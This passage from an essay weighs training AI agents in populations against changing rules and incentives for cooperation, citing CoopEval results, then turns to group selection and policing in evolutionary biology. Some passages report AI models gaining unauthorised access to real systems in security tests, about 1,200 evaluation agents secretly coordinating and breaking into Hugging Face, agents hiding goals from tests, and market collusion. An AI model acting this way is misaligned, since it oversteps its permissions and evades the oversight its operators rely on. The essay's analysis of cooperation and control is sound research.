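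The multipliers make the ten rounds of the Red-Black Game count as 25 ordinary ones. A team that always cooperates against one that always defects finishes with −150 points, and the defector with 150. If both had defected throughout, each would have finished with −75. Compared with mutual defection, unconditional cooperation raises the combined score from −150 to 0, but the defector gains 225 points and the cooperating team loses 75, so such cooperators would soon disappear under selection among individuals.

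Hsing and colleagues state that their main experiments used an opponent that always defects. If that applies to the headline result, the rise from 24.8% to 62.2% means that the trained agent persuaded its teammates to accept exploitation more often. Accepting exploitation is cooperative in the sense that an agent gives something up to increase the total, but few owners would want their agent to do it.

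The best reply is that the weakness comes from the choice of data. The teacher's games included exploiters, so a developer could keep the same games but train on speeches that propose a limited response and a way back to cooperation. Tennant and colleagues' duty-based reward already allows retaliation. Agents can also protect themselves by walking away. In Sugarscape, for example, they remember past partners and can refuse to trade with those who cheated them.

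This reply works for familiar exploiters, but a rival that is still learning can search for whatever the fixed model handles badly. Since all copies behave alike, a trick that works on one should work on the rest. Developers would have to keep finding such tricks and retraining the model. Hsing and colleagues leave open whether their agent's arguments would hold up against strategic deception.

### Whether the training carries over

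Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Recent incidents lend this concern some support. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had been applying the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to its new models since Claude Opus 4.5.

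OpenAI also had less success with training on documents. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The effects of the documents about bad behaviour tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length, and the choice of documents made little difference in realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. The gains that Kutasov and colleagues found did survive later training, but that training was on the same theme, since it targeted harmful behaviour. The gains might not survive months of work on other tasks or training against competing agents.

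The results of training on behaviour are more encouraging. OpenAI researchers found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios broadly improved performance on other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B. The model's behaviour improved in areas they had kept out of training and held up better when prompts urged it to play a hostile character. They got much weaker results with other models, which they attribute partly to the quality of their data and partly to newer models having less room to improve.

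In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Defenders of single-model training can accept that worry, because poor generalisation by models trained alone would favour populations only if agents trained in them generalised better. An agent trained among a few hundred others in one simulated world may also learn habits that work only there.

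Variety helps in either case, and some of it is easy to add. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary chat tasks, added descriptions of tools that the model never needed, and made the background instructions more varied. Training on the altered tasks improved Claude's conduct in the blackmail and sabotage tests faster than training on the originals. A developer can add this kind of variety without another learner, but a written scenario won't adapt, as a rival would, once the model has learned to handle it.

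## The case for changing rules and incentives

A training method only affects the models whose developers use it. In an open marketplace, agents come from many companies and serve people with conflicting aims, and the operator may have no control over the agents' goals. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, therefore argues for redesigning the interaction instead of the agents. The operator can choose what agents see of each other's past behaviour and what agreements they can make, without assuming that every agent has instructions to be considerate or that agents who sacrifice their own gains will survive competition.

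Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, take this view furthest. They think training can't guarantee good behaviour from capable agents, which may develop unintended goals, hide them during tests and treat safety rules as optional. They would keep safety training but also monitor agents as they work, and reward or penalise their actions so that following the rules becomes each agent's best choice. In a companion paper, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and Galisai (2026), also in *Institutional AI*, report that such rules cut severe collusion in a simulated market from 50% to 5.6%. However, penalties only deter an agent that cares about what it would lose.

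In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) makes the more modest claim that the same population can produce very different results under different institutions. He proposes testing this by placing matched populations of agents under different rules. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had already run a similar test in *CoopEval*, giving the same language models the same games and changing only the mechanism through which they interacted.

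### Four ways to change the game

CoopEval compares repetition, reputation, mediation and contracting. Each still lets agents act as they would have in the original game, and none adds points from outside. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is enough to show how they work.

When agents play repeatedly, they can retaliate, as tit-for-tat players do. CoopEval's main experiments used a 0.8 chance of another round after each one. With that probability, an agent facing a tit-for-tat partner earns an expected 15 points by always cooperating and 9 by always defecting.

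The same threat works between strangers if agents have reputations. Partners change every round, but each agent can look up how its new partner has behaved. If everyone defects against agents who have exploited a partner in good standing, new partners carry out the retaliation, and the totals are again 15 and 9.

A record that shows only that an agent defected doesn't distinguish exploitation from retaliation. An agent that meets a known defector gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. But if it defects, its next partner may see only the defection and punish it, which cuts its payoff in that round from 3 to 1. Retaliating gains it 1 point and loses it an expected 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so it does better to cooperate with the defector. A fuller record that shows whom the agent was facing solves this problem but takes more work to interpret.

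Mediation brings in a trusted third party that plays on behalf of any agent that asks it to. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006), who proposed the idea, stress that a mediator can't force anyone to take part. For example, a mediator could announce that it will cooperate if both agents delegate to it and defect if only one does.

| Your points | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
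|---|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **You delegate** | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating to a mediator never scores worse than defecting, and it scores better if your partner delegates too. This depends on the mediator's plan, because if it always cooperated, agents who didn't delegate could exploit those who did. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained mediators alongside the agents. When they trained a mediator only to raise the total score, agents sometimes didn't delegate, either because its aims conflicted with theirs or because they could gain by exploiting those who did. To address this, the researchers added constraints that took each agent's own interests into account.

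Contracting attaches payments to actions. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other *t* points. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 − *t* and cooperating still earns 3, so cooperating is better if *t* is more than 2. If the partner defects, cooperating earns *t*, and defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel, so cooperating is better if *t* is more than 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperating better whatever the partner does. A payment of 1.5 isn't enough, since each agent would then want to do the opposite of the other.

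Selfish agents have good reason to sign the contract, because they can expect 3 points each with it and 1 each without it. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested this on groups of two, four and eight agents, using multi-agent reinforcement learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that could sign contracts reached the highest possible total. Agents that learned together without contracts did much worse, as did agents that could only give each other gifts. All of these agents learned among other learners, so the difference came from the rules.

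Contracts needn't be fair, however. An agent that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can add a fee for signing. If each agent would get 3 points under the contract and the partner would get 1 without it, the partner loses nothing by paying a fee of 2. The partner then ends up with 1 point and the proposer with 5. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this may lower the agents' combined points.

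### Why agents may miss a cooperative equilibrium

Tewolde and colleagues prove that, under each of the four mechanisms, players of any one-shot game can obtain the payoffs of any outcome they all prefer to a Nash equilibrium of that game. They can do so in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing strategy at any point, even after someone else has deviated. Cooperation therefore can't depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

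The theorem holds for repetition and reputation only if the chance of another round is high enough, and reputation also needs the fuller kind of record. With shorter records, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that a Nash equilibrium exists, and it may depend on empty threats. In all the proofs, everyone follows the cooperative plan until someone departs from it, and then everyone returns to the old equilibrium.

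Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If your partner always defects, never delegates and rejects every contract, you gain nothing by doing otherwise. Agents still have to recognise the cooperative equilibrium, expect others to choose it and carry out their own part correctly.

Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, show that whether agents learn to cooperate can depend heavily on their initial strategies. In their model, two learners share an environment that is more likely to collapse when they defect. A number between 0 and 1 sets how much the learners care about future rewards. Below about 0.7 they always learned to defect, and above about 0.85 they always learned to cooperate. In between, the same rules led to either result, depending on how the learners started. Training can therefore matter even if rules mostly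 determine whether agents cooperate, because it supplies their initial strategies.

### What six language models did

Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play five games and collected more than 50,000 decisions. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral names. For mediation and contracting, the models proposed their own mediators or contracts and then voted on which to use.

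Four of the five games were social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players could each contribute a point to a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.5 and split it equally, so each contributor got back only half of its own point. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each gained by undercutting the other's price. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest with another, who could keep the proceeds. The fifth game, the stag hunt, already has a cooperative equilibrium, so the researchers reported it separately.

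The scores below run from 0, which is what players get if everyone defects, to 1, which is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
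| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and less often in the public goods game. These results are weak evidence about the models' dispositions, because the prompts told them to pursue their own points. They do show what a platform could expect from agents with selfish instructions and no mechanism to restrain them.

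Repetition did much better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. One likely reason is that, with three players, an agent that withholds its contribution to punish a free-rider also hurts the other contributor. Barfuss and colleagues note that reciprocity is hard to stabilise among many, mostly anonymous participants. A contract avoids this problem because whoever defects has to make the payment.

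Reputation did worst, and the fuller record that the theorem favours did worse than the short one. The models usually defected against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They may have struggled to interpret the histories, since their written reasoning often mentioned uncertainty about what other players intended.

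Other reputation systems have been more successful. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) built RepuNet, which sustained cooperation among language-model agents in three scenarios. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues improved cooperation by letting agents gossip about each other. Tewolde himself warns that CoopEval compares particular implementations, and that its version of reputation gave agents no way to agree on how to interpret a record. CoopEval's ranking is therefore a poor guide to whether a marketplace should use reputation or contracts.

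Mediation and contracting benefited from the vote, because one well-designed proposal was often enough for everyone. But the gains were very uneven across models. Under contracting, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.557 and GPT-4o 0.450. Payments between agents made this possible, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

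### Selection under different rules

Users may abandon models that score badly, so Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection among the six models. They used replicator dynamics from evolutionary theory, in which a strategy's share of the population grows if it scores above average and shrinks if it scores below. In their version, each step multiplies a model's share by *e* raised to the power of 0.1 times its average payoff against the current population, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

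Suppose half the agents in a population always cooperate, half always defect, and they play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators average 1.5 points and defectors 3. One step multiplies their shares by about 1.16 and 1.35, so after rescaling, the cooperators' share falls to 46.3%. With a contract that makes defectors pay 3 points, cooperators average 3 and defectors 1.5, and the same step raises the cooperators' share to 53.7%.

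The simulation ran for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o lost out to models that cooperated less, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. The average rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracting. The researchers didn't simulate reputation because partners change constantly under that mechanism, which left no suitable way to score one model against another.

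Copying the highest scorers can therefore spread either defection or cooperation, depending on what the rules reward. Whoever builds a training population also has to choose its rules, so if the agents cooperate after training, researchers still have to determine whether the other learners or the rules caused it.

However, the simulation only changed the proportions of six fixed models. None learned, and no new model could enter with a strategy designed to exploit the survivors. A model that did well at first could also fail once the population changed. In a public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen3-30B began with the second-highest score and finished with the second-lowest. The near-perfect scores show that cooperation could beat the kinds of defection these models used, but not that it could resist any attacker.

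### Who enforces the rules

All these results come from simple games with a few labelled actions, known payoffs and reliable records. A contract for real work, such as writing software, has to define what counts as defecting, and someone has to check whether it happened. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) notes that agreements which dictate behaviour can be harder to specify or enforce than those which only transfer rewards. But if a payment depends on behaviour, someone still has to check that behaviour.

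In the experiments by Christoffersen and colleagues, agents couldn't break a contract, because the program changed their rewards automatically. Outside a simulation, a defector might refuse to pay or simply disappear. The expected payment must be above 2, so if the contract sets a payment of 3, an enforcer has to collect it more than two-thirds of the time. Weaker enforcement would be enough if the payment were larger, but only if defectors could afford it.

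Törnberg points out that people can copy or replace agents, or run them under changing identities, which weakens reputation and sanctions. An agent that can discard its name after each defection could earn 5 points with every new partner instead of 3. Distrusting all newcomers would prevent this, but would also penalise honest ones. Törnberg proposes holding an identifiable person or organisation responsible for each agent. That requires an authority able to hold them to account, and Barfuss and colleagues observe that for global public goods such as the climate, no single authority has enough power. Agents could punish each other instead, but this has drawbacks too.

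Agents may also work together to get around rules. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal security evaluations. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up tasks. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the evaluation. The formal rules were designed for isolated agents and did little to constrain a group with its own conventions.

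Even well-enforced rules work only if agents can use them. Under mediation, Gemini with reasoning averaged 0.868 and GPT-4o only 0.243. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Defenders of the institutional view can reply that using rules well requires competence rather than kindness. The models most often cited their own gain when explaining their choices, and many still cooperated.

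This reply works where the rules apply. But a cooperative disposition has to persist without supervision, and the same models scored 0.072 without a mechanism, so their cooperation under contracts is no evidence that they have one. Someone also has to run the mediator honestly and report cheating even when they would gain by keeping quiet. If agents do these jobs, they need either a good disposition or further rules to keep them honest.

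A cooperative disposition also makes rules easier to enforce. Suppose an agent values each of its partner's points at half the value of its own. When its partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 to the agent. Defecting under the contract is worth 5 − *t*/2, because the agent loses *t* points but values the partner's gain of *t* at half that. Any payment above 1 is therefore enough to deter defection, whereas deterring a selfish agent takes more than 2. A contract with a payment of 3 would work even if the enforcer collected it only slightly more than a third of the time.

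## What the major transitions in evolution show about group selection

The animal body is the best-known precedent for cooperation arising in populations. Its cells descend from organisms that lived and reproduced alone, but a liver cell now helps keep the whole animal alive and can't start a new animal of its own. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry named such changes "major transitions". *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts that after a transition, units that once reproduced independently can reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. Genes joined into genomes, simple cells merged into more complex ones, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed.

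West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, add a second condition: so little conflict must remain among the members that biologists can treat the group as one organism. Softmax bases organic alignment on these transitions, so the argument for training in populations depends partly on what drove them.

### Relatives and unlike partners

The biologist David Queller divided the transitions into two kinds, which *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* illustrates with bodies and cells. A "fraternal" transition joins relatives, such as the cells of a body or the insects of a colony. An "egalitarian" transition joins unlike partners. The complex cells of animals and plants began this way, when one microbe took in another of a quite different kind. The descendants of the microbe taken in are the mitochondria, which supply the cell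 with energy.

*Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) attributes low conflict among relatives mainly to kinship, and low conflict among unlike partners mainly to fairness in reproduction. A mitochondrion shares few genes with the cell around it, but it passes to the next generation only when its host reproduces, so it gains nothing by harming the host. Microbes that can move between hosts gain less by helping a host. West and colleagues note that when bacterial lineages evolved from parasites into useful partners, they tended to lose the ability to spread from host to host.

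People and AI systems are also different kinds of partner, so mitochondria are a closer precedent for alignment between them than the cells of a body are. The precedent depends on how the partner spreads. If a company can sell a model to new customers however badly it served the old ones, the model is more like a bacterium that moves between hosts than like a mitochondrion.

### Why a single-cell stage aligns interests

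Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping kin spreads if *rB* is greater than *C*. *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* is their relatedness, meaning how much more likely they are to share a gene than two individuals drawn at random from the population. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so a gene for giving up one offspring to help a sibling spreads if the sibling gains more than two. Clones have a relatedness of 1, so the recipient only has to gain more than one.

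Individuals evolve to help each other when this rule is satisfied, but West and colleagues argue that forming a single organism requires more. Suppose a young insect can raise either its own offspring or its mother's. Its relatedness to its own offspring is 1/2. If its mother mates with one male for life, its relatedness to her other offspring is also 1/2, so it passes on more copies of its genes by choosing whichever option produces more young. If she takes a new mate each time, its relatedness to her later offspring is only 1/4, so helping passes on more copies only if it can raise more than two of them for each of its own. If it could raise one and a half, helping would produce more young in total, but breeding would still pass on more copies of the insect's genes.

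This may explain why colonies with permanently specialised breeders and workers have evolved only where offspring stayed to help parents that mated for life or reproduced without sex. Similarly, organisms that can survive only in multicellular form have evolved only where cells stay together after dividing. A larger benefit from cooperation can't make up for lower relatedness, because the members' interests would still conflict over when to help.

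An animal grows from a single fertilised egg, so all its cells carry the same genes apart from new mutations. A liver cell that keeps the animal alive helps copies of its own genes reach the next generation.

The single-cell stage also limits the spread of selfish mutations. A selfish mutant cell can multiply by exploiting its neighbours, as in cancer. But each of the animal's offspring starts from one cell, so it inherits the mutation in all its cells or in none. A body made entirely of selfish cells has no cooperators to exploit, and it has to compete with bodies whose cells cooperate.

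### Selection within groups and between them

A single-cell stage is the extreme case of a more general condition. In a hypothetical example, two groups have ten members each, with eight cooperators in the first and two in the second. Without cooperation, everyone would have one offspring. Each cooperator gives up one offspring and adds five to its group's total, split equally among all ten members.

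| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit to each member** | 8 × 5/10 = 4 | 2 × 5/10 = 1 |
| **Offspring per cooperator** | 1 − 1 + 4 = 4 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 |
| **Offspring per non-cooperator** | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| **Cooperators in the next generation** | 32 of 42 (76%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

The cooperators' share falls in both groups, from 80% to 76% and from 20% to 11%, because the others get the same benefit without giving anything up for it. But their overall share rises from 50% to 57%, or 34 of 60 individuals, because the more cooperative group grows more. If each group had started with five cooperators, both would have grown equally, and the overall share would have fallen to 42%.

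The Price equation, named after George Price, separates these two effects. When groups start at the same size, it takes the following form, which *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* also uses.

*W* × Δ*P* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + Ave(*w* × Δ*p*)

Here *p* is a group's starting share of cooperators, Δ*p* is the change in that share, and *w* is the group's number of offspring per member. *W* is the average of *w* across the groups, and Δ*P* is the change in the share of cooperators in the whole population.

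The covariance term measures how far the more cooperative groups outgrow the rest. In the example, the group with eight cooperators has a share of cooperators 0.3 above average, and its output of 4.2 offspring per member is 1.2 above the average of 3. The other group is below average by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* formally defines group selection as this term.

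The remaining term is the average loss to cooperators inside their groups, −0.16. The two terms add up to 0.20, and dividing by 3 gives a rise of about 0.067 in the cooperators' share, from 50% to 57%. When both groups have five cooperators, the covariance is zero and only the loss inside the groups remains.

Group selection therefore needs groups that differ from each other, and a small difference may not be enough. With seven cooperators in one group and three in the other, the overall share of cooperators falls to 48%. Goodnight (2005) argues in *Multilevel selection* that *r* in Hamilton's rule is best understood as the proportion of all variation that lies between groups. Multiplying this proportion by the benefit of 5 gives 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 for groups with eight and two cooperators, which is more than the cost of 1, but only 0.16 × 5 = 0.8 for groups with seven and three.

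In the same calculation, if groups of ten form at random from a large population, only a tenth of the variation lies between groups, and the share of cooperators falls on average from 50% to 46%. If each group grows from a single founder, all of the variation lies between groups, so members of a group can't exploit each other, and the share of cooperators rises from 50% to 83%.

*Price's equation made clear* concludes from this agreement between Hamilton's rule and the Price equation that kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of one process, and that the long dispute between their supporters was largely without substance.

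The rise to 57% doesn't last if the groups never break up. Cooperators reach about 64% after three generations, by which time nearly everyone belongs to the more cooperative group. Their share then falls because cheats outreproduce them within that group. Something has to keep sorting cooperators and cheats into separate groups, and a single-cell stage does this in every generation.

### Breeding whole groups in the laboratory

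Experimenters have tested group selection directly by breeding from whole groups. The experiment in Muir's *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996) began in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. Hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. Muir housed each father's daughters together in one cage, then kept or rejected the whole family based on how the cage performed.

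| Measured over a year | Generation 2 or start | Generation 6 or end |
|---|---|---|
| **Hens that died** | 68% | 8.8% |
| **Average days survived** | 169 | 348 |
| **Eggs per hen housed** | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the selected hens survived about as well in shared cages as unselected hens did in individual cages, where 9.1% died.

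ProSocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection* gives a more dramatic version, in which breeding from the best layer in each cage produced vicious hens and fewer eggs, while breeding from the best cages produced peaceful hens and more eggs. Muir's paper instead compares the line bred from the best cages with an unselected line kept one hen to a cage. His figures are strong evidence that selecting whole cages works, but they don't measure what selecting the best layers would have done.

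Goodnight made that comparison more directly in an experiment with the small plant *Arabidopsis*. He grew populations of sixteen plants and selected for large leaves in two ways. In one, he bred from the three populations out of nine with the largest average leaf area. In the other, he bred from the eight plants with the largest leaves in each population. He also selected for small leaves in the same two ways. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, leaf area responded to selection among groups but not among individuals. A likely reason is that a plant can grow large partly by crowding its neighbours, so breeding from the largest plants also produces plants that crowd their neighbours more.

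In an experiment published in 1976, Michael Wade bred flour beetles from the largest groups in one line and from the smallest in another. After nine rounds, groups averaged 178 beetles in the first line and 20 in the second, as Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) recount in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Beetles from the small groups were also more cannibalistic. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* attributes the changes in population size to larvae eating eggs. Selecting whole groups can therefore produce cannibals as readily as cooperators if the group's score improves when members eat each other. A developer who kept the teams of agents that used the least computing power might similarly end up with agents that shut each other down.

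William Ratcliff and colleagues used group selection to study the origin of bodies. They grew single-celled yeast in liquid and each day kept the cells that sank fastest, which favoured cells that stay together because clusters sink faster than single cells. "Snowflake" clusters can appear within a week, through one mutation that stops daughter cells from separating. When a cluster breaks apart, each new cluster passes through a single-cell bottleneck, and *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that this usually leaves all its cells genetically identical. The clusters need no defences against cheats, because their shape keeps unrelated cells out.

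Other researchers repeated the procedure with a yeast species separated from the first by about 100 million years of evolution. Clusters evolved in all ten populations within ten days, but *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports that free-riding single cells survived alongside them. In the longest runs with snowflake yeast, clusters became up to 20,000 times larger over 600 rounds of selection.

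Genetically identical groups don't always respond fastest to selection, however. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compared snowflake yeast, which form genetically identical groups, with yeast whose cells drift together and clump. Over 24 weeks, the clumping yeast came to sink 12 times faster and the snowflake yeast only 1.3 times faster. But sinking speed was only the immediate target of selection, and a fast-sinking clump can still contain cheats.

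Goodnight lists twelve laboratory studies of group selection, and all found a significant response, generally larger than classical theory predicts. One reason is that the theory usually assumed that members of successful groups mix before forming new ones, whereas Wade let each successful group start new groups without mixing. Another is that the theory treated each individual's contribution as independent of its companions, while selection on whole groups can also act on how particular members affect each other.

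### Groups that never became organisms

Many animals and microbes live in groups, but very few groups have become organisms. Szathmáry counts more than twenty origins of multicellular life, but only those of plants, animals and fungi produced what he calls "spectacular" forms. West and colleagues use their two conditions to compare groups.

| Group | Do members depend on the group to reproduce? | Is conflict negligible? |
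|---|---|---|
| **Cells of an animal** | Yes | Yes |
| **Honeybees** | Yes | Yes |
| ***Melipona* bees** | Yes | No |
| **Social aphids** | No | Yes |
| **Slime moulds** | No | No |
| **Humans** | No | No |

Living together for millions of years has not removed conflict among slime mould cells or *Melipona* bees. Slime mould cells live separately until conditions turn harsh, then gather into a stalk that releases spores. The gathered cells are often close relatives, but enough strangers get in for cheaters to benefit. *Melipona* bees depend on their colonies, yet 5–14% of individuals still compete wastefully to become queens.

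The rarity of major transitions is weaker evidence against deliberate group selection than against natural group selection. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions that make group selection most effective: small groups of close relatives, little movement between groups, and the complete removal of groups that fail. Most biologists think these conditions seldom all occur in nature. Muir could impose them by deciding which hens shared a cage and which cages bred, and an AI developer has even more control over which agents meet and which survive.

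Human societies are harder to classify. People cooperate in huge numbers with unrelated strangers, which is closer to what developers want from AI agents than the cooperation between liver cells is. Szathmáry counts human societies with language among the major transitions, and thinks competition between groups with different cultures helped to produce them. West and colleagues disagree, because people can reproduce without their society and often have conflicting interests within it. I find their classification more convincing, since we don't treat a city as a single organism the way we treat a body. If they are right, the kind of cooperation that developers most want to reproduce came about without a major transition, and the history of cells is a poor guide to it.

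### Copies of one model

A developer can produce something that looks very like a clone without breeding. A thousand copies of one model have the same weights, much as the cells of a body have the same genes. In terms of the Price equation, a team of these copies has no variation within it, so no member can spread at the expense of the others.

Copies of a model resemble cells in a body, but they don't necessarily share the same interests. A cell benefits when its neighbours help the body reproduce, because the body's offspring carry the cell's genes. Copies of a model have no comparable tie, and what each one pursues depends on its instructions. In Anthropic's staff market, for example, Claude models bargained for both buyers and sellers, so one copy could be seeking a higher price while another with the same weights sought a lower one.

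Developers could use selection to bring the interests of a model's copies closer together. Suppose they keep whichever model has the best average score across all its copies, and the copies play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two copies that cooperate score 3 each, but if one exploits the other, they score 5 and 0, an average of 2.5. Selection on the average therefore favours models whose copies cooperate with each other. But a copy that exploits a different company's agent still earns its model 5 points, so the same selection favours models that can tell copies from outsiders and exploit the outsiders. A developer who wanted general cooperation would have to count the outsiders' scores too.

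### Which kind of population training the biology supports

The biology supports population-level training by selection, mainly selection of whole groups. Yeast cells came to stick together, and Muir's hens became peaceful, through selection over generations rather than learning. Experiments of this kind can't show whether an agent becomes more cooperative by learning among other learners, as Agarwal proposes.

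Group selection also depends on differences between teams, which shrink when agents move from one team to another. This conflicts with giving each agent many different partners, which helps it learn to deal with strangers. Goldsby and colleagues tested the effect of movement between groups using digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. They divided the programs into 400 groups, rewarded individual programs most for one particular task, and copied the groups whose members performed the widest range of tasks. When offspring always stayed in their parent's group, groups evolved to perform an average of 4.5 tasks out of five. The average fell to 3.0 when 5% of offspring moved to another group, and to 2.1 when 20% moved.

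When the same groups are kept together, some of what selection produces can depend on the particular partners and disappear with new ones, as another of Goodnight's experiments showed. He kept two species of flour beetle together and selected whole communities for traits such as the size of one species' population, and the communities responded. He then paired beetles from the selected communities with a partner species that had no history with them. The evolved differences in how often beetles left their containers reappeared, but the differences in population size did not. A cooperative disposition has to survive a change of partners, so a developer who selects whole teams would need to test their members with unfamiliar partners afterwards.

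Developers can also protect cooperators by giving every agent its team's average score. In the worked example, cooperators lost ground inside each group because the others had more offspring. If every member had its group's average number instead, that loss would disappear, and the overall share of cooperators would rise from 50% to 62% rather than 57%. Averaging scores has the same effect in training, whether the team is a thousand copies of one model or a thousand different ones. Natural selection seldom evens out reproduction like this, but honeybee workers partly do so among themselves by destroying eggs that other workers lay.

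## What policing adds, in insects and in artificial agents

Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which can develop into males. Yet about 99.9% of workers never try to lay, and other workers destroy 99% of the eggs laid by those that do, according to the University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution*. Destroying these eggs is an example of what biologists call policing, which is action by group members that prevents or punishes selfish behaviour by other members. Group life alone doesn't produce the same restraint. *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* reports that when a colony loses its queen, the policing stops and about 40% of the workers lay.

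### Why workers destroy each other's eggs

In 1988 the biologist Francis Ratnieks worked out when natural selection favours worker bees that police each other. His argument depends on how bees inherit their genes. A male has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. Two workers with the same father therefore share all the genes they got from him, which make up half of their total, and on average half of those they got from their mother, so their relatedness is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Workers with different fathers share only the mother's part, so their relatedness is 0.25.

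If a queen has *k* mates who father equal numbers of workers, average relatedness among workers is 0.25 + 0.5/*k*. A worker's relatedness to a sister's son is half that, 0.125 + 0.25/*k*.

| Queen's mates | Own son | Brother | Average sister's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| **2** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **10** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to any other males in the colony. If the queen mated once, the worker's next closest male relatives are her sisters' sons, so she has no genetic reason to stop her sisters from laying. If the queen mated with more than two males, the worker is on average more closely related to her brothers than to her sisters' sons, and she gains by removing her sisters' eggs to make room for the queen's. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, so each worker would do best to lay eggs herself and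 destroy other workers' eggs. When they all do this, hardly any worker has a son, even if none of them cares about the colony. A year after Ratnieks published this argument, he and Kirk Visscher reported that honeybee workers do kill each other's eggs.

Policing also makes it less worthwhile for a worker to try to lay eggs. Without policing, a worker who lays produces some sons, but the colony loses her work. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that in large colonies the gain and the loss balance when the share of workers laying is (1 − *R*)/(1 + *R*), where *R* is average relatedness among workers. That share is 14% if the queen mates once, 33% if she mates twice and 54% if she mates ten times, so honeybee relatedness is far too low to explain why almost no workers lay. With effective policing, the colony still loses a laying worker's work, but she almost never produces a son, so selection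 favours not trying. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks call this restraint "acquiescence" in *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004).

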